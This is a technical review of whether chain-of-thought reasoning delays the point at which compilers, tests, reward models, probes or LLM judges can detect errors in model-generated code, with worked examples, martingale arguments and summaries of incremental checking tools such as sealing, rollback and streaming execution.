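# Does chain-of-thought prompting delay the point at which a verifier can detect errors in generated code?

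## What it means to detect an error before the program is finished

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers. When the answer is a program, the model first works through the problem in prose, perhaps choosing an algorithm and listing edge cases, and then writes the code. This can lead to better programs, but it also changes what a verifier can check and when. A compiler cannot check prose, so a mistake in the reasoning may go unnoticed until the model writes the code. However, a verifier that can read prose could reject a flawed plan before any code exists. Whether reasoning delays error detection or brings it forward therefore depends on the verifier and on how delay is measured.

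Detecting errors early matters because language models write from left to right, and everything they have written becomes input for what comes next. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev et al., 2026) points out that every token after the first unrecoverable error may rest on invalid assumptions and be wasted. According to *Verifiers in the Loop* (Zhou, Christodorescu et al., 2026), models also tend to continue along a bad path once the preceding text contains a mistake. Stopping a doomed attempt early saves computation and gives the next attempt clean text to start from. But a false alarm throws away a program that would have worked, so early warnings are useful only if false alarms are rare.

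### Writing code with and without reasoning

Language models produce text in tokens, chunks of a few characters such as a short word or a bracket. Given the prompt and all the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one, appends it, and repeats until a special end token comes up. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, write the probability of a whole output *y* for a prompt *x* as a product:

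p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

This formula does not distinguish prose from code. Reasoning affects the program only as part of the text that later tokens depend on. The text up to any token is a prefix. In direct generation, the model starts writing code immediately, so nearly every prefix consists of code, whereas with chain-of-thought prompting the early prefixes are all prose.

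According to *Uncertainty-Guided Chain-of-Thought for Code Generation with LLMs* (2025), Wei and colleagues proposed chain-of-thought prompting for mathematics and logic, and Kojima and colleagues then found that the instruction "Let's think step by step" could by itself elicit a chain of thought. *Structured Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Code Generation* (2023) adapted the technique to programs by asking for steps built from program structures (sequences, branches and loops).

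Since then, developers have used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards, to produce reasoning models. These write long reasoning before the answer without being asked. According to OpenAI's developer guide, its models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per response, and OpenAI does not show these tokens to customers. Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking* says that customers see at most a summary, written by a different model.

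Some current models also can't be compared with and without reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 reject requests to turn reasoning off. *Reasoning*, a page in the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, lists models that still allow it, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek's current models. According to the same page, GPT-5.6 models may skip reasoning on prompts they classify as easy, even at high reasoning settings. Experimenters who turn reasoning on should therefore check that the model used it.

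### What each kind of verifier needs to see

A verifier is anything that judges whether a program is correct or will turn out correct. Verifiers differ a good deal in the input they accept.

A compiler takes a whole program as input and checks that the code obeys the language's grammar and type rules. A test suite runs code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, so it needs at least one runnable unit, usually a function. Zhou and colleagues run such verifiers only at structural boundaries, meaning the end of a statement, block, function or program, and each run returns pass, fail or not applicable. If a response opens with two pages of reasoning, the verdict is "not applicable" for both pages.

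Tests usually provide the ground truth as well. Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, labels a program correct if it passes every test in a benchmark's suite, but notes that an incomplete suite can miss defects. Klassert excludes responses in which the model runs out of tokens while still reasoning and never reaches the code. Another researcher might count these as failures. Because long reasoning makes them more likely, the choice could bias a comparison between code generated with and without chain-of-thought.

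Learned verifiers accept a wider range of text. An outcome reward model scores a complete response, whereas a process reward model scores each reasoning step separately, a distinction that *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) bases on how much of the response the model evaluates at a time. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, write the score of step *t* as

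r_t = σ(f(x, s₁, …, s_t))

where *x* is the problem, *s₁* to *s_t* are the steps so far, *f* is the trained network and σ squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1. The steps can be prose or code. What the number means depends on the training: some developers aim at the correctness of the step, others at its plausibility or at progress towards a solution. A step can be perfectly true and lead nowhere, so these come apart.

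A general-purpose language model can also judge code without being trained as a verifier, an approach called LLM-as-a-judge. Its verdicts then depend heavily on its instructions. *Parallel Prefix Verification for Speculative Generation* (2026) includes a prompt for judging half-written code. The prompt tells the judge to answer "Correct" by default, to forgive missing code, and to object only to clear logic bugs, code for an unrelated problem or the absence of any code. A judge with these instructions should raise few false alarms, but it should also let through a plan that is merely unpromising. Some judges reason before they give a verdict. Zhang and colleagues train verifiers to write a critique first, then use the probability of the word "Yes" as the score. The verifier's reasoning is separate from any reasoning by the model that wrote the program.

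Prose is harder to grade than code. *SEER* (2025), which presents a method for generating reasoning and code together, gives one reason: tests can check a finished solution, but the reasoning behind a wrong solution may still contain valid steps. A verifier that reads reasoning has no equivalent of a failing test.

A probe can work without any written output. As a network processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations or the hidden state, at each token and layer. A probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers to predict some property of interest. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, applies a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers, to the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, when the model has read the task but written nothing. An alarm at that point is a forecast that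 the model will fail at the task, since there is no code yet that could contain a mistake.

Probes require access to the network's internals, which companies that sell closed models do not normally provide, and a process reward model cannot score hidden reasoning. With the strongest commercial models, an outside verifier therefore has mostly the final code to check, however much reasoning came before it.

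### When an error becomes fixed, visible and flagged

Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues illustrate the timing of errors with a short Rust function. Line 2 makes `tag` a read-only view of the start of a message, line 3 deletes that part of the message, and line 4 uses `tag`. The function cannot compile because Rust forbids changing a value while a read-only view of it is still in use. When the model has written only the letters `tag` on line 4, the function can still be completed correctly, because those letters might begin a longer name that the model has yet to define. Once the model adds the full stop after `tag`, no continuation compiles. An ordinary compiler reports the conflict only after the model has finished the function at line 8.

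In that example, the error becomes unavoidable and detectable at the same token, but it is reported later. Most bugs are less clear-cut. A program that compiles but computes the wrong thing may never reach a point where every continuation fails, since the model could still replace the faulty part. A sentence of reasoning never rules out a correct program either, because the model can retract it in the next sentence. For errors like these, it makes more sense to ask how likely the model still is to produce a correct program.

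Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, do this for mathematics problems. They freeze the text at token *t*, let the model continue freely *N* times, and take the share of continuations that reach the right answer:

p_t = (correct continuations from token t) / N

The recoverability of a prefix is the probability that a continuation from it reaches the right answer. Ko and colleagues estimate it from 64 continuations per token and mark a token as a cliff when the probability falls by more than 0.1 plus a margin for sampling noise. In one of their examples, it drops from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at a later one. Neither drop occurs at the visible miscalculation, a wrong value of 443. The model then writes "But wait" and starts correcting its arithmetic, the probability rises to 0.80, and the final answer is right. A verifier that stopped the attempt when the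 probability was lowest would have discarded a correct solution.

Three events need separate names. An error becomes likely when recoverability falls, and becomes fixed in the strict case where no continuation can succeed. It becomes visible when the text first contains something wrong that a competent reader could point to. It is flagged when a given verifier reports it. The order can vary, since a probe may flag a failure before anything is visible and a test may flag it long afterwards. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, sets out a similar, older engineering vocabulary of faults, errors and failures, which are roughly the cause, the wrong internal state that results, and the wrong behaviour that users meet.

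The separation matters particularly for reasoning, which can lengthen the gap between a bad decision and its discovery without changing when a test fails relative to the code. Suppose a model chooses a bad algorithm in the second paragraph of its reasoning, and the resulting code compiles. A test then fails at the end, just as it would have without the reasoning, but the model made the bad decision before it began writing code.

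### Measuring how early

The detection point is the earliest prefix at which a verifier has caught a stated share of failures at a stated false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct programs it wrongly flags. The false-alarm rate is necessary because a verifier that flags every program at the first token would catch every failure. A detection point might be reported as "half of the failures by token 800, with alarms on 5 percent of correct programs".

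When a verifier repeatedly checks a growing prefix of a program, its false-alarm rate has to be measured per program rather than per check. If each of 100 checks had an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, a correct program would have a 63 percent chance of triggering at least one.

Compile errors allow a stricter standard. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues call a checker of partial programs complete if it never rejects a prefix that can still become a valid program, and sound if it never accepts a prefix that can't. A complete checker gives no false alarms about compilation, but it may detect real errors late.

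Many researchers instead report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a verifier scores a random correct program above a random incorrect one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Suppose a verifier gives three correct programs scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two incorrect ones 0.6 and 0.2. The correct program scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one correct and one incorrect program, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An alarm on every score below 0.65 would catch both incorrect programs but also flag one correct program. An alarm on scores below 0.3 would catch only one incorrect program, with no false alarms. AUROC does not determine which threshold to use. It also applies only to the position at which the verifier read the response, so a high value at the last token is no evidence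 of early detection.

Researchers can find a detection point with a procedure that *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses on agents, which are models that act over many turns. They first record a complete run, then present each prefix of it separately and compare the verdict with how the run ended. They need the complete recording because if a verifier halts a run, no one can tell whether it would have succeeded.

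The time of detection can be measured in several ways. Counting tokens from the start of the response tracks the computation spent. Measuring the share of the whole response puts short and long answers on one scale, but that share is unknown until the response ends, and padding at the end makes the same detection look earlier. Counting only code tokens ignores the reasoning. Klassert reads hidden states at the first token of the response, the first code token, the last code token and the last token overall. The first two positions nearly coincide in direct generation, but thousands of tokens may lie between them in a reasoning model's response. A delay on one measure may therefore not be a delay on another. For example, a long passage of reasoning makes the compiler's report come later in tokens since the start, even if the report concerns the same line of code as before.

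### Detecting, locating and correcting

A verifier can detect that a program contains an error without locating it. In *Reading Decisions Before Spans*, Gong and Chen (2026) work with a language-model verifier that commits to either an empty list of errors or a first entry before it writes where any error is. Someone who only needs to know whether there is an error can stop the verifier at that point, but finding the location requires generating more tokens. Klassert likewise treats judging a response and ranking its suspicious lines as separate tasks with separate labels. The labels for whole responses come from test results, and those for lines come from comparing each faulty program with a repaired version.

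The place where a verifier reports an error may also be the wrong place to fix it. Zhou and colleagues describe a Rust program that passes ownership of a message to a function and then prints the message. The compiler reports the error at the print statement, because the program no longer owns the message by then. Copying the message at that line is too late, so it has to be copied at the earlier call. Their system therefore rewrites the latest statement first, and if the same error recurs, it widens the rewrite to the surrounding block and then to the function.

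Correcting an error, unlike detecting it, requires writing new text that is right. Self-correction means a model revising its own output. The model may have outside feedback, such as a compiler message, or only its own judgement, which is a rather different situation. A model might recognise a bug in a program that someone shows it and still, after misreading the task in its reasoning, write the same bug on every attempt. For that model, detecting the error earlier would save tokens without producing a better program, unless the retry also dropped the reasoning that led to the bug.

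## What can be worked out before any experiment

Probability theory implies that reading more of a response cannot make an ideal verifier less accurate on average, but it does not determine whether any improvement comes sooner or later when the response begins with reasoning.

### The chance of passing as a response grows

Let Y be 1 if the finished program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. Let V_t be the probability that Y = 1, given the prompt and the first t tokens, if the model continues as it normally would. This is the recoverability that Ko and colleagues estimated by sampling. Sampling continuations at every step takes too much compute for a verifier, so *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) describes training a predictor on such estimates and using it instead.

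Suppose V_t is 0.6 and the model is about to write one of two tokens. With probability 0.75 it writes a token that raises the chance of passing to 0.7, and with probability 0.25 it writes one that lowers the chance to 0.3. The average is 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6, which is where it started. The numbers had to work out this way, because the chance of passing now is just the average of the chances after each possible next token, weighted by how likely the model is to write it:

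E[V_{t+1} | prompt, first t tokens] = V_t

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. V_t moves up and down within a response, but its expected change, given the text so far, is always zero. If chain-of-thought prompting raises the pass rate, V_0 already includes the whole improvement before the model has written a word, because V_0 is an average over the reasoning the model might write. Averaged over many responses to the same prompt, the chance of passing does not rise during the reasoning.

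Call a verifier ideal if it outputs V_t exactly. At token t+1 it still has the first t tokens and could ignore the new one, so at any given false-alarm rate it catches at least as many failures as before. The variance of V_t across responses expresses the same fact:

Var(V_{t+1}) = Var(V_t) + E[(V_{t+1} − V_t)²]

The last term is never negative, so the variance never shrinks. Once the program is finished, V_t equals Y (assuming the tests always produce the same result on the same program). The ratio Var(V_t)/Var(Y) therefore rises to 1, and it measures how much of the outcome is settled by token t. With a pass rate of 0.6, Var(Y) is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If, after 50 tokens, half of the responses have a 0.9 chance of passing and the other half have a 0.3 chance, Var(V_t) is 0.09 and the ratio is 0.375. The ratio starts at zero for a single prompt but higher for a mixed set of tasks, because the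 prompts alone separate easy tasks from hard ones.

The martingale property also limits false alarms. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, analyse a filter that steps in whenever V_t would fall below a threshold c. Their outcome is whether a response is safe, but the proof works for any yes-or-no outcome. For one prompt with pass rate p, their bound becomes

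P(V_t ever falls below c | the program passes) ≤ c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p

With p = 0.6 and c = 0.1, at most 7.4 percent of correct programs ever trigger an alarm. This bound does not depend on the length of the response, so thousands of tokens of reasoning would not weaken it. However, the bound requires the true V_t. A learned estimate may break it, so Einbinder and colleagues retune the threshold on held-out safe responses.

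*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to set thresholds for verifiers with arbitrary scores. The method records the most alarming score that each successful run reaches at any step, then sets the threshold so that few successful runs ever cross it. When a cut-off was applied to the raw score instead, a verifier with a nominal false-alarm limit of 40 percent flagged 60 percent of the successful runs on a question-answering dataset. With the corrected procedure and a better test statistic, the same verifier flagged 31 percent of successful runs and caught 78 percent of unsuccessful ones. The experiments covered mathematics and question answering rather than code, but the lesson also applies to comparing prompts. An experimenter should set the threshold separately for each prompt, over whole responses, because a response with reasoning gives an imperfect verifier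 many more chances to raise a false alarm.

Real models also don't update like V_t. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's initial belief predicts how its belief will change as it reasons. For an ideal forecaster, the slope of that relationship is zero. They found that models commonly moved further in the direction they already leaned when forecasting events, answering value-laden questions and reviewing papers, and that chain-of-thought reasoning was among the techniques more prone to this. A separate model scored the beliefs, and none of the tasks involved code. If a model that judges code has the same tendency, it might keep its first impression despite later evidence against it, and reading further might not help it much.

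### Why the result does not rank two prompts

The argument so far compares a longer prefix with a shorter prefix of the same response. It doesn't extend to comparing a response with reasoning to a direct response, because the two prompts produce different texts, programs and pass rates, and token 100 of one has no counterpart in the other. Each prompt has its own curve of Var(V_t)/Var(Y). Both curves rise to 1, but either could be higher before then.

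Two extreme cases show how far apart the curves could be. If the reasoning only restates the task, V_t hardly changes while the model writes it, and everything a verifier could learn is delayed by the length of the reasoning. If the reasoning specifies every detail of the program, an ideal verifier could work out the test results before the code begins.

Real reasoning falls somewhere between these. In *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) describe the range with conditional mutual information, which is how much knowing the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the code. They use this measure conceptually and rely on proxies such as pass rates and token counts in their experiments. A high value would mean that the reasoning largely determines the code, but a verifier would still have to work out whether that code passes, which may be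 as hard as solving the task.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model makes 100 attempts at a task with each prompt, and that 40 attempts fail with each. In both conditions, 24 of the failures come from a wrong plan and 16 from coding slips.

Suppose a model generating code directly writes 200 tokens, and a wrong plan becomes visible at token 40 and a slip at token 150. With reasoning, it writes 300 tokens of prose before the 200 tokens of code. A wrong plan then becomes visible at token 100, in the prose, and a slip at token 450, in the code. An ideal reader flags each error as soon as it is visible and raises no false alarms. A test suite can't detect either error until the program is finished.

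| Detection | Prompt | Tokens since the start | Share of the response | Code tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal reader, wrong plan | Direct | 40 | 20% | 40 |
| Ideal reader, wrong plan | With reasoning | 100 | 20% | 0 (200 tokens before the code) |
| Ideal reader, coding slip | Direct | 150 | 75% | 150 |
| Ideal reader, coding slip | With reasoning | 450 | 90% | 150 |
| Test suite, any failure | Direct | 200 | 100% | 200 |
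| Test suite, any failure | With reasoning | 500 | 100% | 200 |

With reasoning, the reader finds the wrong plan 60 tokens later, at the same share of the response, and 200 tokens before any code exists. Whether reasoning delays detection of that error therefore depends on which of these three measures is used. For slips, reasoning delays detection in tokens and in share of the response, but not in code tokens. For the test suite, the only delay is the 300 tokens of prose.

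Wrong plans make up 60 percent of the failures, so a reader that must catch half of the failures reaches its detection point when the wrong plans become visible, at token 40 or token 100. A reader that must catch 90 percent has to wait for the slips, at token 150 or token 450. Once the wrong plans are visible, 24 of the 100 attempts have no chance of passing and the other 76 each have a chance of 60/76, or about 0.79. The variance ratio Var(V_t)/Var(Y) is then 0.47, so catching 60 percent of the failures accounts for slightly less than half of the variance in the outcome.

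A later alarm can save more tokens than an earlier one if the response is longer. Stopping at the wrong plan saves 160 tokens in direct generation and 400 with reasoning, even though the alarm comes later with reasoning. Real reasoning can be much longer than 300 tokens. Jin and colleagues give about 200 to 700 tokens for structured reasoning and 2,000 to 7,000 for reflective reasoning.

The curves cross with a small change, if the model names its plan in the first sentence of the reasoning, at token 20 instead of token 100. Between tokens 20 and 40, the reader has caught 60 percent of the failures with reasoning and none without it. The two conditions are then level until token 150, when the slips become visible in direct generation, which stays ahead until token 450.

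The example leaves out a good deal. *UniCode* (2025), which presents a benchmark for code reasoning, gives some support for a distinction between plans and slips. Its analysis of failed programs separates wrong choices of algorithm from logic and indexing bugs, and finds that wrong choices of algorithm remain a primary problem. But when some of the models it covers failed, they had usually made several mistakes at once, and a program with both a wrong plan and a slip would fit neither group.

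A more serious omission is self-correction. Suppose that in 24 of the 60 successful attempts the model had also written a wrong plan at token 100, then corrected it before starting the code. A reader that flagged every wrong plan on sight would raise false alarms on 40 percent of the correct programs. At token 100, V_t for an attempt with a wrong plan would be 0.5 instead of 0. The error would be just as visible as before, but a verifier with a strict false-alarm limit would have to wait to see whether the model corrected it. Direct generation leaves less room for such correction, so a visible error in code may be stronger evidence of failure than the same error in prose.

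### When reasoning removes the easy errors

The example also kept the same 40 failures in both conditions, which is unrealistic if reasoning helps. Suppose reasoning prevents 20 of the 24 wrong plans and none of the slips. Then 80 of the 100 attempts pass, and the 20 failures are 4 wrong plans and 16 slips. The reader has to wait for the slips to catch half of the failures, so its detection point is token 450, or 90 percent of the way through the response. In direct generation it was token 40, or 20 percent.

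Even when only code tokens are counted, the average detection point moves from 40 tokens to 150, although no individual error has become visible later in the code. This apparent delay is the composition effect, which occurs because reasoning has removed most of the errors that were easy to detect early, raising the average over the remaining failures.

A verifier can catch a larger share of failures in one condition than in the other and still miss the same number in both, so it helps to count the undetected failures as well. Suppose that after 40 tokens of code, the verifier has caught 24 of 40 failures per 100 attempts in one condition and 4 of 20 in the other. Its detection rates are 60 percent and 20 percent, but 16 failures remain undetected in each condition. Researchers can also report detection points separately for each type of error, provided that they sort errors by the same rule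 in both conditions.

Some evidence suggests that better generators make errors that are harder to detect. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. The verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak generator, but only 17 percent of those by Qwen3-32B, a strong one. Stronger generators made fewer surface errors, such as self-contradiction, and carried their mistakes consistently through otherwise well-structured solutions. These results give the composition effect some empirical support, but the study compares different models on complete solutions, so it doesn't establish that adding reasoning to one model makes the errors in its code harder to detect.

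In the same experiments, verifiers accepted correct solutions less often on hard problems, partly because they made mistakes when solving the problems themselves. If reasoning lets a model solve harder problems, a verifier will wrongly reject more of its correct programs. Keeping the false-alarm rate fixed then requires a more cautious threshold for flagging errors, so the verifier will catch some failures later or not at all.

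The composition effect can also work in the opposite direction. According to *IndustryCode* (2026), a benchmark of industrial programming tasks, chain-of-thought reasoning improves logic but often makes low-level syntax less precise. For instance, models may copy text from the problem description verbatim into the code. A compiler catches such errors easily. If reasoning replaces subtle logical failures with syntax errors, a compiler will catch a larger share of the failures, and detection will seem to improve even if no verifier reads the reasoning.

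### What formal results prove about checking prefixes

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that checking prefixes can greatly reduce the number of calls to a generator. Suppose a generator writes 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the only acceptable output is a string of D zeros. Generating complete strings until one is right takes D × 2^D calls on average. With a perfect prefix verifier, which rejects each 1 immediately, the average is 2D. For D = 20, that is 40 calls instead of about 21 million. The paper also constructs a task on which every method without a prefix verifier needs at least 2^(D−1) calls on average.

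Their perfect verifier tests a narrower condition than V_t does. It accepts a prefix if at least one acceptable completion exists, however unlikely the model is to write it. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model can always retract its reasoning, so this verifier must accept every prefix of the prose and can't flag an error until the code begins. To flag a bad plan in the prose, a verifier has to judge by the probability of an acceptable completion, and it then risks a false alarm.

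Botta and colleagues also tried the idea on a simple coding task. They had CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model, write test cases for a Python function that appends an item to a list. After each token, a small classifier read the model's activations and could make the model erase and rewrite the last four tokens, up to four times. The share of requested test cases that were both correct and distinct rose from 66.0 to 71.4 percent, compared with 66.3 percent for a classifier with random outputs. This modest gain on one narrow task depended on intervening rarely. The classifier worked better when it intervened only if the estimated chance of a valid continuation was below 0.1 instead of 0.5.

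A verifier that learns to find errors must trade off objecting too early against objecting too late. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies a verifier that reads a chain of reasoning and names the first faulty step, after which an expert reveals the right answer. It is a soundness mistake to name a step after the true one or miss the error, and a completeness mistake to name a step before it. The verifier starts with a finite list of candidate rules for judging steps, one of which is perfect, and discards those that the expert's answers contradict.

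If the verifier follows the majority of the remaining candidates, every mistake eliminates at least half of them. With 1,024 candidates it makes at most 10 mistakes, but some of these may be late. To never be late, a verifier must reject whenever any remaining candidate does. Each false alarm may then eliminate only one candidate, so in the worst case the verifier makes 1,023 mistakes, all false alarms. Permitting a single late mistake lowers the limit to 44. Balcan and colleagues consider late mistakes more harmful in many applications, because the generator builds on the accepted error, whereas after a false alarm it can try again.

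These theorems make the strong assumptions that one of the candidate rules agrees with the expert on every step and that each step can be judged from the problem and the steps before it. A plan to use a greedy algorithm may contain no false statement and still make a correct program impossible, and a verifier that checks only validity would accept it. The theorems also count late alarms without measuring how late they are. An alarm one step after the error counts the same as an alarm twenty steps after it, so the results put no limit on the length of the delay.

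Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*, address the risk of throwing away a good attempt. Their system writes the opening tokens of a reasoning step N times, scores each version with a process reward model, and completes only the most promising ones. They bound the probability of rejecting the version that would have scored best:

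P(best version rejected) ≤ (N − 1) × exp(−Δ²/(4σ²))

Here Δ is the smallest gap between the expected early score of the best version and that of any other, and σ describes the noise in the scores. With 16 versions and a gap of six times the noise, the bound is about 0.2 percent. With a gap of four times the noise it is 27 percent, and with a gap of twice the noise it exceeds 100 percent and is uninformative. The proof assumes that early scores rank the versions correctly on average, which is much of what someone deciding whether to reject early would want to know. The "best" version is the one that the same reward model scores highest at the end of the step, so if a wrong solution gets the highest score, the bound applies to that solution.

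Cheshmi and colleagues add a toy model in which every token contributes an independent amount to the final score. The correlation between the score after τ tokens and the score after all L tokens is then √(τ/L), so a correlation of 0.8 requires 64 percent of the text. In the worked example, that would be token 128 of the direct response and token 320 of the response with reasoning, 20 tokens into its code. If evidence accumulated this evenly, reasoning would delay detection in proportion to the length it adds, and it would make sense to measure the point of detection as a share of the response. A wrong choice of algorithm doesn't fit the model well, because it can decide the outcome within a few tokens.

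In the paper's experiments on mathematics benchmarks, the correlation between the reward model's partial score and its score at the end of the step was above 0.78 after 32 tokens and above 0.9 after 64. Early rejection cut computation by a factor of 1.4 to 9 without reducing accuracy. These correlations don't measure how early the reward model could have predicted a wrong final answer, let alone a failing program.

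## Compilers, type checkers and tests run while the model writes

Several research groups have built tools that check code while the model is still writing it, whereas an ordinary compiler needs the complete file. Their results show roughly how early a verifier can catch errors once there is code to check. They are less informative about whether reasoning delays detection, because in most of these experiments the visible answer began with code.

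### Making an unfinished file compile

Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues turn a prefix into a complete program that an ordinary compiler can check, a step they call sealing. In the Rust function described earlier, `tag` is a view of a message, and the next line deletes the opening part of that message. Once the model has written `let prio = tag.`, their tool keeps the use of `tag`, adds a placeholder that can stand for a value of any type, and closes the function. The standard Rust compiler rejects this sealed program for the same reason it would reject the finished one. The tool maps the error message back onto the model's own text, adds both to the prompt, and has the model start again.

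Sealing must not create errors of its own. A name that is undefined now may be defined further down the file, so the tool withholds errors about such names until the model can no longer define them. Unfinished loops can also produce false errors. If the loop body gives up ownership of a variable, the compiler reports that the variable can't be used on the second pass, although the model may be about to assign it a new value. The tool therefore ends the unfinished body with a command that halts the program, so the compiler doesn't check a second pass.

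Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues have a computer-checked proof, for a small language modelled on Rust, that sealing never causes a false alarm and that a check made just after a complete statement misses no dead end. For real Rust, they argue informally, one language construct at a time, that sealing causes no false alarms.

They tested the tool with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 5.3 Codex, Gemini 3.5 Flash and four open-weight models. The tasks were to translate C libraries into Rust and to write small programs against recently changed Rust libraries. Without feedback, an average of 65.9 percent of outputs failed to compile. Repeated compiler feedback on complete files reduced this to 20.7 percent, and adding checks while the model wrote reduced it to 13.1 percent. These checks also gave the highest unit-test pass rate in 11 of the 14 combinations of model and task.

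To measure timing separately from repair, they replayed 961 faulty files at 50 tokens per second while the checker ran alongside. They compared each report with the place the compiler marks as the first error when given the whole file.

| What the compiler checks | Median delay after the first error | Mean position of the report in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed prefixes | 3 lines | 33.3% |
| Completed functions only | 14 lines | 40.3% |
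| The complete file | 89 lines | 100% |

The mean of 33.3 percent is very close to a bound of 32.7 percent that ignores the time the checks take, so a faster compiler would hardly help. The mean delay for sealed prefixes is 27.7 lines, far above the median. In the slowest quarter of cases, 90.5 percent of the errors involved missing names, imports, methods or functions. The tool detects these errors late because it deliberately holds back reports of them to avoid false alarms.

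### Going back to a safe point

Tools differ in how much code they discard after finding an error. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues restart the file. Zhou and colleagues save a checkpoint whenever a statement, block or function passes its checks, and return to a recent checkpoint after a failure. They tested this by translating 300 C programs into Rust and adding types to 150 JavaScript programs to turn them into TypeScript.

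With one attempt per program, 16.3 percent of the Rust programs written by the small model Qwen3-4B compiled without checks during writing, and 47.0 percent compiled with checks and rollback. When both methods could make further attempts within the same token budget, the Rust rates were 72.3 percent without checks and 82.0 percent with them, and the TypeScript rates were 33.3 and 46.0 percent.

Much of the benefit comes from how the method responds to an error after detecting it. On 100 of the C programs, the full method reached 85 percent. A variant that ran the same checks but stopped each attempt at the first error, leaving the repair to the next attempt, reached 70 percent. Rolling back without showing the model the error message gave 74 percent.

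The gain was also limited to compilation. Zhou and colleagues ran the C programs and their Rust translations on the same inputs and compared the outputs. With early checks, 8.3 percent of translations behaved correctly on every input, against 9.3 percent without them, a difference that chance could easily explain. Running a compiler earlier finds the same errors sooner, but it still does not detect a wrong algorithm that compiles.

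### Running statements as they appear

Some errors that a compiler misses show up when the code runs. *Executing as You Generate* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents EAGER, a tool that runs a Python script while the model is writing it. A language model never edits a token it has written, so each finished statement is final. EAGER parses the incoming text, waits for one more token if a statement might continue, and then sends the statement to a Python session that keeps earlier variables. If a statement crashes, EAGER can stop the model immediately.

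EAGER waits for the complete program before running code that changes files, uses the network or reads the clock, because such code can't safely run early. It also holds back function definitions until there is other code to run with them, because defining a function doesn't execute its body. A bug inside a function therefore goes undetected until a later statement calls the function, and a script that prints the wrong number without crashing produces no error.

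On three data analysis and plotting benchmarks, the median error occurred about 35 percent of the way through the code. This isn't really comparable to the similar figure for Rust, because it is a median for crashes in short scripts and the Rust figure is a mean for compile errors.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether stopping early helps models repair errors. They gave each model the error message with either the code written up to the crash or the complete program, and asked it to continue with a fix. On the three data benchmarks, all seven models resolved a larger share of errors from the partial code, by 2.1 to 44.3 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini gained the most, rising from 32.3 to 76.6 percent on DSBench. Sun and colleagues suggest that a complete but faulty program anchors the model to its original logic.

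The fourth benchmark, GitChameleon, asks for code that works with a particular version of a library. Four of the seven models did worse when they started from partial code, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini fell from 82.5 to 67.5 percent. The code after the crash often showed the script's intended use of the library, which helped the model find the version mismatch. In all these comparisons, "resolved" means only that the original error did not recur. The repaired script may still give a wrong answer, so the gains may overstate the improvement in correctness.

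### Training a judge of half-written code

Many bugs neither stop compilation nor cause a crash. ROCODE, an early system of this kind from 2024, combined program analysis with tests and backtracked when either found an error. According to Zhou and colleagues, it returned to the line the analyser had reported or, if that did not help, to the statement where the model's uncertainty had been highest. It could detect some faults in partial code, but it had to run the complete program on test cases to find wrong behaviour.

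In *SemGuard*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a small model (1.3 billion parameters) to spot such bugs without running the code. They collected pairs of nearly identical contest submissions, one correct and one incorrect, and cut both off at the line where the incorrect one went wrong. When several lines differed, another language model chose the line. The small model was trained to tell the correct fragments from the incorrect ones.

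This judge scores the code after every new line, starting with the second. If the score is 0.5 or lower, the system deletes the line, makes its first token less likely and tries again. After at most three samples, it keeps the best-scoring version.

DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B solved 38.1 percent of the test tasks with this judge, compared with 30.3 percent under ordinary sampling and 35.8 percent with ROCODE. On LiveCodeBench, a set of harder and more recent problems, the judge raised the model's success rate from 7.7 to 10.0 percent. A weaker judge with 770 million parameters lowered the success rate on the first set of tasks to 28.3 percent, below ordinary sampling.

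Wang and colleagues measured how often the judge wrongly rejected a code fragment, using 30 tasks from each of three benchmarks. For each rejected fragment, they had a model write 100 completions and counted the rejection as a false positive if any completion passed the tests. Three graduate annotators assessed the remaining fragments. For most tasks, no more than 40 percent of the judge's rejections were false positives. ROCODE's average false-positive share was above 50 percent on all three benchmarks.

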